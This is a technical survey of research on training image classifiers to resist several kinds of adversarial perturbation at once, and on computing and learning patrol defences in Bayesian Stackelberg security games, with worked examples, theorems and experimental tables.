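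The theorem holds however complex the classifier is and however much training data or computing time it uses. The attackers don't need access to the classifier, because the two changes depend only on the input and its label. Choosing a classifier at random therefore can't help here, although it helped the operator who had only filters A and B.

The choice of norms matters because it determines how large a perturbation each reversal requires. Reversing x₀ requires a perturbation of size 2 in any norm. Reversing all 10,000 weak features requires one of size 0.04 in ℓ∞, 4 in ℓ2 and 400 in ℓ1. Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2, such as ℓ1.5 and ℓ3.

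The trade-off depends just as much on the attackers' budgets. With the same data and norms but an ℓ1 budget of only 0.9, the trade-off disappears, because x₀ keeps its sign and the classifier that uses x₀ alone is right 97.7% of the time against both attackers.

### What a prior gains

Tramèr and Boneh give the two attackers equal weight. A bound for unequal weights follows from theirs by simple arithmetic. If p is the probability of the ℓ∞ attacker, then

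pR∞ + (1 − p)R₁ ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (R∞ + R₁) ≥ min(p, 1 − p)

With an even prior the risk is at least 50%, so the defender can do no better than guessing. With nine ℓ∞ attackers to every ℓ1 attacker, the bound falls to 10%. The classifier that uses x₀ alone comes close, with a risk of 0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 12%. If the proportions are reversed, a classifier that sums the weak features also has a risk of about 12%. Both classifiers fail completely, or almost completely, against the rarer attacker.

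On this data, only a defender with a lopsided prior over attacker types can do better than guessing. The average risk over the types is at least 50% for every classifier, and the union risk and the worst-type risk are never below that average. A defender who trains against either of them therefore can't improve on always answering +1.

The size of the improvement depends on how lopsided the prior is. With a 60/40 split, using x₀ alone still gives a risk of about 41%. The improvement also depends on attackers keeping to one method. If a share s of the ℓ∞ attackers in the 90/10 population can also make the ℓ1 change, they always defeat the x₀ classifier, and its risk rises to about 12% + 88% × s. Once s exceeds about 0.43, guessing is better than using the classifier.

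### Rotations and translations

Theorem 2 applies the same idea to an uploader who rotates or shifts the picture slightly. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and treat a small rotation or shift as a rearrangement of the grid that can move x₀ to any of N positions. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives 7 × 7 = 49 positions. For technical reasons, x₀ now follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α.

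The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them doesn't help the attacker, who gains only by moving x₀. A classifier can ignore all N positions and use the remaining weak features, but then the ℓ∞ attacker can defeat it. If it relies on x₀, the attacker can move x₀ among its neighbours, where a value near 1 doesn't stand out because about eight of 49 draws from a standard normal distribution will exceed 1 by chance.

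Besides hiding x₀, the attacker can usually find a weak feature among the N positions whose value looks like a strong feature of the opposite label, and swap it into x₀'s place. Tramèr and Boneh show that this produces almost the same distribution as reversing x₀ directly, with a discrepancy that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The argument from Theorem 1 then gives an average risk of at least one half minus a term of that size.

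Tramèr and Boneh also estimated the bound numerically for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has a risk below 10% against the ℓ∞ attacker, and another does against rotations and shifts, but no single classifier has an average risk below about 42.5% across the two. Because this result is slightly weaker than the ℓ1 result, they call these perturbations nearly mutually exclusive.

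*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It starts with a linear classifier whose answer doesn't change when the picture shifts and wraps around at the edges. Such a classifier must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the picture's average brightness. Suppose that pictures in one class have a single white pixel somewhere on a grey background, and pictures in the other have a single black one. On a 32 by 32 picture, the averages differ by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so changing every pixel by slightly more than 0.001 is enough to make the classifier mistake one class for the other. A non-linear classifier could look for the odd pixel instead, but Singla and colleagues show that some very wide networks also draw linear boundaries in simple cases.

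The trade-off is milder when the rotation is random rather than chosen by an attacker. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues study random transformations in a variant of the data model, where x₀ stays in place and the other features shift around it. Their Theorem 2 shows that if a classifier's error rate under ℓ∞ attack is h, its accuracy after a random transformation is at most h × p₀/(1 − p₀). Equivalently, if its error rate after a random transformation is r, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack is at most 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − r)/p₀. If x₀ is right 70% of the time (p₀ = 0.7), a classifier with 95% accuracy after random transformations can have at most 59% under ℓ∞ attack.

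However, a classifier that uses x₀ alone has accuracy p₀ in both tests, because the transformation doesn't move x₀ and the ℓ∞ budget in the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, 4/√d, is too small to reverse it. The theorem therefore rules out only classifiers that exceed p₀ in both tests. This limit is serious when p₀ is 70% but not when it is 98%.

### Attackers who combine methods

Theorems 1 and 2 concern attackers who make one kind of change to each input. Tramèr and Boneh call an attacker affine if it divides its budget between two kinds of change, with shares β and 1 − β that can vary by input. When rotations and shifts get a share β of the budget, x₀ can reach βN positions instead of N.

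Claim 3 is that an attacker gains nothing against a linear classifier by mixing perturbations from two norm balls. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the full ℓ∞ budget moves the sum by 400 and the full ℓ1 budget moves it by 2. Half of each moves it by 201, so the attacker does better using the full ℓ∞ budget alone. The claim holds for any data distribution, and also for a network that is linear within the two balls around each input, even if it is nonlinear elsewhere.

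Non-linear classifiers can lose this protection. Tramèr and Boneh give an example with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η and an ℓ1 budget of 3. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, their classifier adds 3 to its score if x₀ is positive and subtracts 3 if x₀ is negative, then adds 0.02 times the sum of the weak features. For an input labelled +1, the weak features contribute 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.

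The ℓ∞ attacker can lower the weak features' contribution to the score by 6. The ℓ1 attacker can also lower the score by 6, by reversing the sign of x₀, but its remaining budget has almost no effect on the weak features. When x₀ is right, the classifier therefore withstands either attack if the weak features contribute slightly more than 3. This gives a union risk of about 33%, well below the risk of guessing.

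An affine attacker with β = 2/3 has an ℓ∞ budget of η and an ℓ1 budget of 1, which is just enough to move the mean of every weak feature to zero and set x₀ to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier's risk is at least 50%. A defender could therefore train successfully against the union of these two sets and still have no defence against an attacker who mixes them. Linear classifiers also fail against the union here because, by Claim 3, their union risk equals their risk against the affine attacker.

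Theorem 4 is the opposite result for rotation combined with faint noise. It covers linear classifiers that give x₀ the largest weight and every other feature a smaller positive weight, with N above 2. An example shows why combining the attacks helps, where one unit is the most that a full ℓ∞ attack can take away from a classifier's score. An input starts 1.1 units on the right side of the boundary, and the best available swap of x₀ moves it exactly 1 unit toward the boundary. Either attack alone leaves it 0.1 units on the right side.

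The swap moves x₀ to only one new position, so it uses 2 of, say, 49 positions in the attacker's budget and leaves 47/49 of the budget for noise. Together, the swap and the noise lower the score by about 1.96 units and defeat the classifier. Tramèr and Boneh show that inputs like this occur with positive probability. Their theorem guarantees that combining the methods does more damage, but it doesn't establish how much more.

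Dividing the budget may also understate the threat, because an uploader who has rotated a picture by the full amount can still add the full amount of noise. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, analyse this stronger attacker in nearly the same data model, and argue that people can't tell pictures altered both ways from ones that have only been rotated. They prove that no linear classifier is right more than half the time if the ℓ∞ budget is 2η and x₀ can be moved to an eighth of all positions.

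The proof narrows down the weights a good linear classifier could have. Positions that x₀ can't reach should get no weight, because the noise makes the features there point to the wrong label. The reachable positions should all get equal weight, because the attacker would otherwise move x₀ to the one with the least weight. But x₀ then has the same weight as each of the many weak features. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, x₀ contributes about 1 to the sum, while the roughly 1,250 weak features contribute −25 on average.

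### How much combined attacks reduce accuracy

Both groups also tested combined attacks on neural networks trained against the union. Tramèr and Boneh used 1,000 test images per network. To combine rotation with noise, they drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, added the strongest noise they could find within the remaining budget, and kept the most damaging result. Rowe and colleagues searched a grid of rotations and shifts for the worst one, then added noise at full strength.

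| Test | Pictures | Methods combined | Budget | Union accuracy | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation | Divided | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation | Divided | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Divided | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Rowe and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation | Full for both | 91.3% | 44.5% |
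| Rowe and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation | Full for both | 49.9% | 14.3% |

The divided attacks follow the pattern the theory predicts. Adding rotation lowers the networks' accuracy by 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, while mixing two norm balls lowers it by only 3. Tramèr and Boneh consider the 3-point drop consistent with Claim 3, since networks are close to linear near the data. Strictly, the claim predicts no drop, so either these networks are not quite linear or the extra attack exposed weaknesses that the separate attacks missed.

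The falls are much larger with full budgets, but the two CIFAR-10 results aren't directly comparable because Rowe and colleagues trained their networks differently and used an ℓ∞ radius about twice as large. Their results are better evidence on whether a defender can prepare for combined attacks. When they trained a network on a random mixture of noisy, rotated and combined pictures, its accuracy under the combined CIFAR-10 attack rose from 14.3% to 35.3%, while its union accuracy fell by less than one point. A defender who expects combined attacks therefore has good reason to include them in training, although even this network lost 14 points of accuracy when the attacker combined the methods.

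### From the model to real photographs

Theorem 1 holds because the attacks make inputs with opposite labels indistinguishable. The usual attack budgets don't do this to photographs, since a person can still see what a picture shows after faint noise, a few repainted pixels or a small rotation. If human vision counts as a classifier, then some classifier resists all three attacks reasonably well, so the theorem can't apply literally to those pictures.

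Tramèr and Boneh accept that their distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial statistical patterns, some of which behave like the weak features in the model. If so, the theorem explains why a network that learns to ignore those patterns might become easier to defeat in another way. It can't establish how large the effect is on photographs, or whether a network with better features would still face it.

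In the model, a defender who knew which attacker had altered an input could avoid the trade-off by using x₀ against the ℓ∞ attacker and the weak features against the ℓ1 attacker. Theorem 1 holds only because the defender can't tell this from the altered input, but real attacks are sometimes recognisable. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could send pictures with black edges to a network trained on rotations, and all others to a network trained on ℓ∞ noise. That would achieve the best possible average risk against the two separate attacks, though not necessarily the best union risk.

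Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, develop this idea into a defence for several norms. They prove that, on a toy task, different attacks produce different distributions of inputs, which makes it possible to tell the attacks apart. Their system first guesses the type of attack and then passes the image to a network trained against that type. They also show that when an attacker alters the image to fool the first stage, the attack tends to be less effective against the second. Their proof doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because it concerns different data, but it does mean that the trade-off depends on whether the altered inputs reveal which attack was used.

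The size of the signal also matters. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches. In their data model, one patch carries the whole signal and the others contain only noise. They prove that adversarial training can bring the error under attack close to zero if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and larger than the attacker's budget. They treat one threat model at a time, so they don't show that a network can resist a union. But their result resembles the case where the ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 0.9, because in both cases the attacker can't reverse the main signal and the defender can still use it. Experiments would be needed to tell whether photographs have such a signal.

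Trained networks do show a trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh found that training against several attacks at once usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each separately. Better training might remove some of that gap. Maini and colleagues, who trained networks against unions of norm balls in 2020, attribute part of the poor performance of earlier methods to a failure to minimise the worst-case loss. We therefore can't tell from the gap alone how much of it is unavoidable.

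## Computing and learning a defence from a prior over attackers

In Tramèr and Boneh's data model, only a defender who knows that one attacker is much more common than the other can do better than guessing. The defender therefore has to find out how common each attacker is and compute the best defence against that mix. Game theorists have studied both problems, mostly for patrols and checkpoints, where the defence is a set of probabilities instead of a neural network.

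### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets, A and B, standing at A with probability x and at B otherwise. The defender loses 10 if A is attacked while unguarded, and 6 if B is. If the attacked target is guarded, the defender loses nothing and the attacker gains nothing. Type 1 attackers value A at 10 and B at 6, as the defender does. Type 2 attackers value A at 2 and B at 6.

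A type 1 attacker expects 10(1 − x) from A and 6x from B, so it prefers A when x is below 0.625. A type 2 attacker expects 2(1 − x) from A and 6x from B, so it prefers A only when x is below 0.25. When x is between 0.25 and 0.625, type 1 goes to A and type 2 goes to B.

A defender who prepares for the worst type chooses x = 0.625. The expected loss is then 3.75 at either target, so it is the same against any attacker, including types the defender did not consider.

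Now let p be the share of type 2 attackers. For x between 0.25 and 0.625, the expected loss is

10(1 − p)(1 − x) + 6px

This is linear in x, so the best plan is at one end of the range. At x = 0.625 the loss is 3.75 whatever p is. At x = 0.25 type 2 is indifferent between the targets, and if it chooses B, which is better for the defender, the loss is 7.5 − 6p. The second plan is better when p is above 0.625, and at p = 0.9 its loss is 2.1. A defender who doesn't want to rely on how type 2 breaks the tie can choose x = 0.26 and lose 2.14 instead.

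The prior reduces the loss only if it is roughly right. If the defender chooses x = 0.25 and every attacker is type 1, the loss is 7.5, twice that of the worst-case plan. The opposite mistake adds less to the loss. A defender who stays at 0.625 when every attacker is type 2 loses 3.75 instead of 1.5. A defender who believes that p is 0.9 still gains from the prior if the true share is 0.7, but not if it is 0.6.

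The defender can also choose a compromise such as x = 0.4, where the expected loss is 2.76 if p is 0.9 and 6 if every attacker is type 1. This plan limits the loss from a wrong prior, though it is not the best plan for any value of p.

### The general problem and the Harsanyi transformation

In general, the defender plays action d with probability x_d, and type i appears with probability pᵢ. If the defender plays d and type i makes attack a, the defender gets uᵢ(d, a) and the attacker gets vᵢ(d, a). The defender's problem is

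max over x of Σᵢ pᵢ Σ_d x_d uᵢ(d, aᵢ(x))

where aᵢ(x) is the attack that maximises type i's own expected payoff, Σ_d x_d vᵢ(d, a), with ties broken in the defender's favour. This is hard to solve because aᵢ(x) can jump from one attack to another after a tiny change in x, and the defender's payoff jumps with it. In the guard game with p = 0.9, the loss is about 7.5 when x is just below 0.25 and 2.1 when x reaches 0.25.

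With a single type of attacker, the defender can take each attack in turn and find the best x among those that make the attacker choose that attack. Each search is a linear program, meaning it maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints, and computers solve these quickly. The defender then keeps the best x found.

The Harsanyi transformation extends this method to several types by merging them into one attacker, who decides in advance what to do as each type. The merged attacker's options are all the combinations of one attack per type, and the payoffs are averages weighted by the prior. The guard game has four combinations, shown here for p = 0.9:

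| Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Values of x that lead to this | Best x | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| A | B | 0.25 to 0.625 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| B | A | None | – | – |
| B | B | 0.625 to 1 | 0.625 | 3.75 |

The second row has the lowest loss, 2.1, so its plan is the best. But the table grows quickly with the number of types, because n attacks and K types give n^K rows. Three attacks and ten types give 59,049 rows, and an eleventh type raises that to 177,147.

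### Why the problem is hard

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, starts from results that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006. With one type of attacker, solving one linear program per attack finds the optimal strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. With several types, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

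Good approximations are hard to guarantee too. A simple method is to pick one of the K types at random and play the best commitment against that type alone. This guess is right with probability 1/K, so if payoffs are never negative, the defender earns on average at least 1/K of the best possible payoff. Letchford and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee substantially more unless P = NP, even if attackers have only two attacks to choose from.

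Preparing for the worst type instead of using a prior doesn't make the computation easier. Letchford and colleagues prove that even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can reliably distinguish games in which the defender can secure a payoff of 1 against every type from games in which some type can always hold the defender to 0.

These results depend on the attackers having goals of their own. If every type only wants to maximise the defender's loss, the loss to each type is the largest of several linear functions of x, and a single linear program can minimise either the worst of these losses or their weighted average. The problem becomes hard when the defender has to steer attackers towards the attacks that do least harm. The hardness proof for a known prior uses games in which certain pairs of types can't both be steered, so the defender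 has to find a large group of types that contains no such pair, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

Computation time also depends on the number of defender actions. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) divide the possible commitments into regions within which no type changes its attack. The guard game has three such regions. With ten types, three attacks and still only two posts, each type changes its attack at most twice as x rises from 0 to 1, so there are at most 21 regions, although there are 59,049 combinations of attacks. They show that an algorithm can list the regions and solve one linear program in each. This takes polynomial time when the number of defender actions is fixed, but their bound on the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of actions.

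### How DOBSS keeps one response per type

Patrol problems can have hundreds of defender actions. For such games, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, developed an algorithm called DOBSS, short for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver. It avoids listing the combinations by giving each type its own set of variables. The variable qᵢₐ is 1 if type i makes attack a and 0 otherwise, and each type makes exactly one attack. Another variable, bᵢ, is the highest payoff available to type i. For every type and attack, DOBSS requires that

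0 ≤ bᵢ − Σ_d x_d vᵢ(d, a) ≤ (1 − qᵢₐ)M

where M is a very large number. The inequality on the left makes bᵢ at least as high as the payoff from any attack. For the attack that type i makes, the right-hand side is zero, so bᵢ must equal that attack's payoff. The attack is therefore a best response. For all other attacks, the right-hand side is so large that it has no effect.

In the guard game with x = 0.25, type 1 expects 7.5 from A and 1.5 from B. Setting q to 1 for B would require b to be both at least 7.5 and equal to 1.5, which is impossible, so the constraints allow type 1 to attack only A.

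The defender's expected payoff contains products of x_d and qᵢₐ, which aren't linear. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable and adds constraints that make the variable equal the product. This gives a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers), which standard software can solve.

Paruchuri and colleagues prove that this method finds the same optimum as the Harsanyi transformation. The types don't affect each other's payoffs, so a combination of attacks is best for the merged attacker exactly when each attack in it is best for its own type. If one type had a better attack, the merged attacker could improve the combination by changing only that type's attack.

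With three attacks and ten types, DOBSS needs 30 zero-one variables. These can still represent all 59,049 combinations, and in the worst case the software has to examine every one. It rarely does, because it can discard a group of combinations once it proves that none of them beats the best solution found so far.

### How fast DOBSS runs

Paruchuri and colleagues timed DOBSS on games in which a security robot patrols two houses in some order and a robber chooses one to rob. They created up to 14 types of robber by adding random amounts to a base set of payoffs, generated 20 games of each size, and stopped any run after 30 minutes. They compared DOBSS with the method that solves one linear program per combination, and with a program that finds the defender's best Nash equilibrium, meaning the stable outcome that is best for the defender when both sides move at once.

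| Houses | Combinations with 14 types | The two older methods | DOBSS with 14 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,384 | About 1,000 seconds with 14 types | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 4.8 million | Finished only up to 7 types | Under 10 seconds |
| 4 | 268 million | Finished only up to 5 types | Up to 400 seconds |

The older methods had a slight advantage in this test because their times exclude the Harsanyi transformation, which DOBSS doesn't need. The equilibrium program also gave worse defences in the four-house games, with payoffs almost 8% below the optimum on average, because it doesn't account for the benefit of committing first.

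A fourth method, ASAP, came closer to DOBSS in speed. It allows the defender only a limited choice of probabilities. In games with five to seven houses, it took 62% longer than DOBSS on average and sometimes wrongly reported that a game had no solution, in up to 20% of cases with seven houses.

DOBSS also slows down as games grow. With seven houses and more than eight types, almost every run reached the 30-minute limit. The runs used an ordinary desktop of the time and would be faster today, but the number of combinations still multiplies with every added type. All the robbers were variations on one basic case, so the results may not carry over to attackers whose goals differ sharply.

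The patrol-scheduling system at Los Angeles International Airport used DOBSS on a problem with 784 defender actions and up to four attacker types, each with eight possible attacks. Jain, Pita and colleagues report a solution time of about 80 seconds in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security*. Four types with eight attacks each give only 4,096 combinations of attacks, so this is better evidence that DOBSS can handle many defender actions than that it can handle many attacker types.

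Later algorithms discard combinations before the main search. Jain, An and Tambe describe one, HBGS, in *Security Games Applied to Real-World*. It solves games with only a few of the types and uses the results to rule out combinations in the full game. In the guard game, for example, no x makes type 1 attack B while type 2 attacks A. If a larger game with the same two targets included both types, a solver could immediately discard a quarter of the combinations.

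### Learning the mix from past attacks

DOBSS needs the probability of each attacker type as an input. A defender who is attacked repeatedly may be able to learn these probabilities, with some losses along the way. Researchers measure these losses by regret, the total payoff from playing the best fixed commitment in every round minus the defender's actual total payoff. If regret grows in proportion to √T over T rounds, the average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

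Personnat and colleagues study a defender who knows what each type wants but not how common it is. Each round's attacker comes at random from the same mix. Their model allows several attackers per round. For one attacker per round, K types, m defender actions and n attacks, their bounds are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

- If the defender sees the attacker's type after each round, regret is at most √(KT) or √(mT log(KnT)), whichever is smaller.
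- If the defender sees only the attack, regret is at most K√T log T or √(K^m n^(2m) mT log T), whichever is smaller.
- No method can guarantee regret below √(min(m, K)T), even if the defender sees the types.

When the defender sees the attackers' types, it can achieve the first bound with a simple method, which is to play in each round the commitment that would have done best against all the attackers so far. The number of types hardly matters if the defender has few actions, because the defender only needs to estimate each commitment's average performance. This can take far less data than estimating the probability of every type.

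In the guard game, the choice of target can reveal the attacker's type. If x is between 0.25 and 0.625, an attack on A comes from type 1 and an attack on B from type 2. If x is above 0.625, both types attack B and the defender learns nothing about p. A cautious defender who stays at x = 0.65 would therefore never discover that x = 0.25 was better.

In this game the defender can learn p with little extra loss. At x = 0.6 the types choose different targets, so the defender can tell them apart, and the expected loss is 4 against type 1 and 3.6 against type 2, close to the 3.75 of the worst-case plan. If 18 of the first 20 attacks are on B, p is probably above 0.625 and the defender can move to x = 0.25. When p is near 0.625, the defender must see far more attacks to be sure which side of it p is on, but the choice of plan matters less. At p = 0.65, for example, the expected losses of the two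 plans are 3.6 and 3.75.

Letchford and colleagues give a general method for learning the mix of types from attacks alone. For each type, the defender finds two similar commitments between which only that type changes its attack. The defender then plays each commitment long enough to measure how often every attack occurs. The share of attacks that shifts is that type's share of the population. For example, the attacks on A stop when the guard moves from x = 0.6 to x = 0.65, so their share at x = 0.6 was type 1's share. The method needs at most two such periods per type. However, they admit that the losses during these periods may be too high for real security work, and suggest that the method might be better suited to electronic commerce.

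Both groups assume that attackers don't try to mislead the defender, but a type 1 attacker who plans to return has a reason to mislead. At x = 0.6, attacking B instead of A lowers this attacker's expected payoff by 0.4 per round. If the defender concludes that most attackers are type 2 and moves to x = 0.25, the attacker's expected payoff from A rises from 4 to 7.5, so one attack on A makes up for more than eight rounds of pretending. The assumption is safer when each attack comes from a different person with no interest in later rounds.

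### When attackers' goals are unknown

Learning becomes much harder if the defender doesn't know the attackers' payoffs either. Bollini and colleagues prove that if the defender sees only the attacks, any learning method can suffer regret that grows exponentially with the precision of the payoffs. If each payoff takes at most B bits to store, regret can reach the order of 2^(2B) over a similar number of rounds, even in some games with only a few actions and types. For B = 32, this is about 2^64, or 18 billion billion.

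The proof uses a large family of games. In each game, the defender gains only by choosing a commitment from one small region, where every attacker type makes the one attack that is good for the defender. The regions of different games don't overlap, and commitments outside the right region give the same feedback in every game, so the defender can only try one region after another.

A real defender may not need to find such a small region. Letchford and colleagues, who also study unknown payoffs, ignore regions below a minimum size, partly because a solution in a tiny region could be too unstable to use. A police force, for example, couldn't control its patrol frequencies to one part in billions. Bollini and colleagues' result rules out a guarantee for every game, but it doesn't show that learning from attacks fails in typical games.

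If the defender also learns each attacker's type, regret of about √T is possible again, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bollini and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm that works in stages, each with a tolerance ε:

1. It estimates how common each type is from about 1/ε² rounds and sets aside types that are too rare.
2. It varies the commitment to find where each remaining type switches from one attack to another.
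3. It drops commitments that are worse than the best by more than about ε, halves ε and starts again.

In the guard game, the second step would locate the switching points at 0.25 and 0.625. If type 2 made up one attacker in 50, each test of its behaviour would take 50 rounds on average, so the algorithm delays testing rare types. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a type with probability below ε can change the average payoff by at most ε. But if one rare attacker could cause a catastrophe, the 0-to-1 scale would have to cover that loss, and even a small ε could represent a large loss.

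The regret bound also depends on the size of the game and is polynomial only if the number of defender actions is fixed. Earlier work showed that exponential growth with that number is unavoidable even with a single attacker type.

### What it means to learn an attacker's type

In a model, the defender sees the attacker's type after each round, but in practice someone has to investigate to find it out. A defender who doesn't know the payoffs can still use the type as a label, to recognise that tonight's attacker is the same kind as one from last month, even if nobody knows what either wanted. Police might get such labels by arresting and questioning people, and a computer-security team might get them from the tools an intruder leaves behind.

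The defender usually can't tell an attacker's type from the attack alone. On the photo site, for example, a faintly altered picture doesn't show whether the uploader can also use the few-pixel method.

The labels are also likely to be incomplete. An operator can't label an upload that the filter missed and nobody reported, and people whom the defence has deterred don't appear in the records. If some types are better at avoiding detection, their recorded shares will be too low. The √T bounds assume a correct label after every round, so they don't apply to a defender with incomplete labels.

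### Attackers who don't come from a fixed population

A defender may have no reason to believe that the mix of attackers is constant, so some researchers let an adversary choose the sequence of types. The defender then has no prior to learn, and regret compares the defender with the best single commitment for the sequence that occurred. In the guard game, that commitment depends only on the share of type 2 in the whole sequence.

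A defender who always plays the plan that would have worked best so far can do badly here. Suppose the adversary sends type 1 whenever the guard's plan is x = 0.25, and type 2 whenever it is x = 0.625. The recorded share of type 2 then stays close to 0.625, and the defender keeps switching between the two plans. The defender's average loss is 0.375 × 7.5 + 0.625 × 3.75, or about 5.16, whereas staying at x = 0.625 would have given an average loss of 3.75, and this gap does not shrink with more rounds.

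The defender can avoid this by adding random amounts to the record before choosing a plan, so that the adversary can't predict the choice. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method for a defender who sees the types afterwards, and proves regret of order √T. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one attacks can change from round to round, but the defender knows every type's payoffs.

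In 2015, Balcan and colleagues studied adversarial sequences with one attacker per round. According to Chen and colleagues, Balcan's group obtained regret over T rounds of order √T with full information and T^(2/3) with partial information. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464. The partial-information bound is higher because the defender has to set aside rounds for exploration.

Chen and colleagues reduce the bound for partial information to √T within their model. Their defender sees only one total payoff per round, which doesn't reveal who attacked. The method expresses the payoff of every candidate commitment in terms of a small set of basic ones, so each round's total helps estimate all of them. The defender learns which commitments work without identifying the attackers. However, it needs the attackers' payoffs to work out how the commitments are related.

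A defender can have low regret and still suffer heavy losses for long periods. Suppose type 2 attacks the guard's targets for 500 nights, and type 1 for the next 500. A defender who starts at x = 0.25 and then chooses x from the recorded share of each type loses 1.5 per night during the first half. After type 1 arrives, the recorded share of type 2 takes 300 nights to fall to 0.625, and the defender loses 7.5 per night during that time. The defender then switches to x = 0.625 and loses 3.75 per night. The total loss is 3,750, the same as for the best fixed commitment, so the regret is zero. A defender who noticed the change immediately would have lost 2,625.

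These guarantees also require the adversary to choose the type before the defender randomly picks a plan for that round. An adversary who saw x first and then sent the most harmful type would be the worst-type attacker from the start of the example. Against that adversary, learning from past attacks doesn't help, and the best plan is x = 0.625 every night.

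## Experiments that train one classifier against a union of attacks

The guard's best schedule is a single probability, which a computer can find exactly, but nobody can find the best parameters exactly for a neural network with millions of them. The photo site's operator has to train a filter, try every attack on the list, and count the pictures the filter still classifies correctly under all of them. Researchers have run such experiments on small photographs and handwritten digits since about 2019.

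### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of extending adversarial training to several attacks. Both start by attacking each training picture once for every perturbation set. The "max" strategy then trains the network only on the version with the highest loss, which matches the union risk. The "avg" strategy trains on every version and averages the losses, as a defender with an equal-weight prior would. If the faint attack brings the loss on a picture to 2.0 and the few-pixel attack brings it to 0.5, "max" trains the network to reduce the 2.0 and "avg" trains it to reduce the mean, 1.25. Both strategies need computation in proportion to the number of attacks.

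Training against an ℓ1 attacker also required a better attack. Each step of the ℓ1 version of PGD changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, so it takes many steps to alter a useful number of pixels. Tramèr and Boneh's alternative, SLIDE, spreads each step over the values with the largest gradients, such as the top 1%.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 (about 0.016) and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255 (about 7.8). A separate experiment paired the same ℓ∞ attack with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. The experiments tested each network with several attacks for each norm. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly.

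| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1: union | ℓ∞ and ℓ1: average | ℓ∞ and rotation: union | ℓ∞ and rotation: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4 | 44.9 | 8.7 | 40.0 |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1 | 60.0 | – | – |
| Rotation only | – | – | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| "Avg" | 59.4 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| "Max" | 61.1 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 72.4 |

Networks trained against a single attack scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1. One network that matched both scores would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, which it would reach if the ℓ1 attack succeeded on every picture where the ℓ∞ attack did. "Max" scored 5.1 points lower than that.

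The union and average figures for "max" also show how much the two attacks overlap. Of the test pictures, 61.1% survived both attacks. The average survival rate across the two attacks was 64.1%, which is 3 points higher. A picture that survived exactly one attack counts as half in that average, so about 6% of the pictures survived exactly one and about 33% survived neither. An uploader who already has one of the two methods can therefore raise their success rate against this network by at most 6 points by acquiring the other.

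"Max" beat "avg" by 1.7 points. This is weak evidence that it is better, because each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 pictures. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, so the two objectives had little room to differ. The shortfall appeared on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more of the training set because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks.

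### Gradient masking on handwritten digits

Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10, on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its union accuracy was only about 50%, although MNIST had looked like an easier test and separate networks resist the three types of attack on it well.

Part of the cause was gradient masking, which occurs when a network's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though a successful perturbation exists. Most pixels in MNIST are black, with a value of 0. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 had learned first-layer filters that ignore pixels below a threshold, so the ℓ∞ attacker gained nothing by changing the black pixels.

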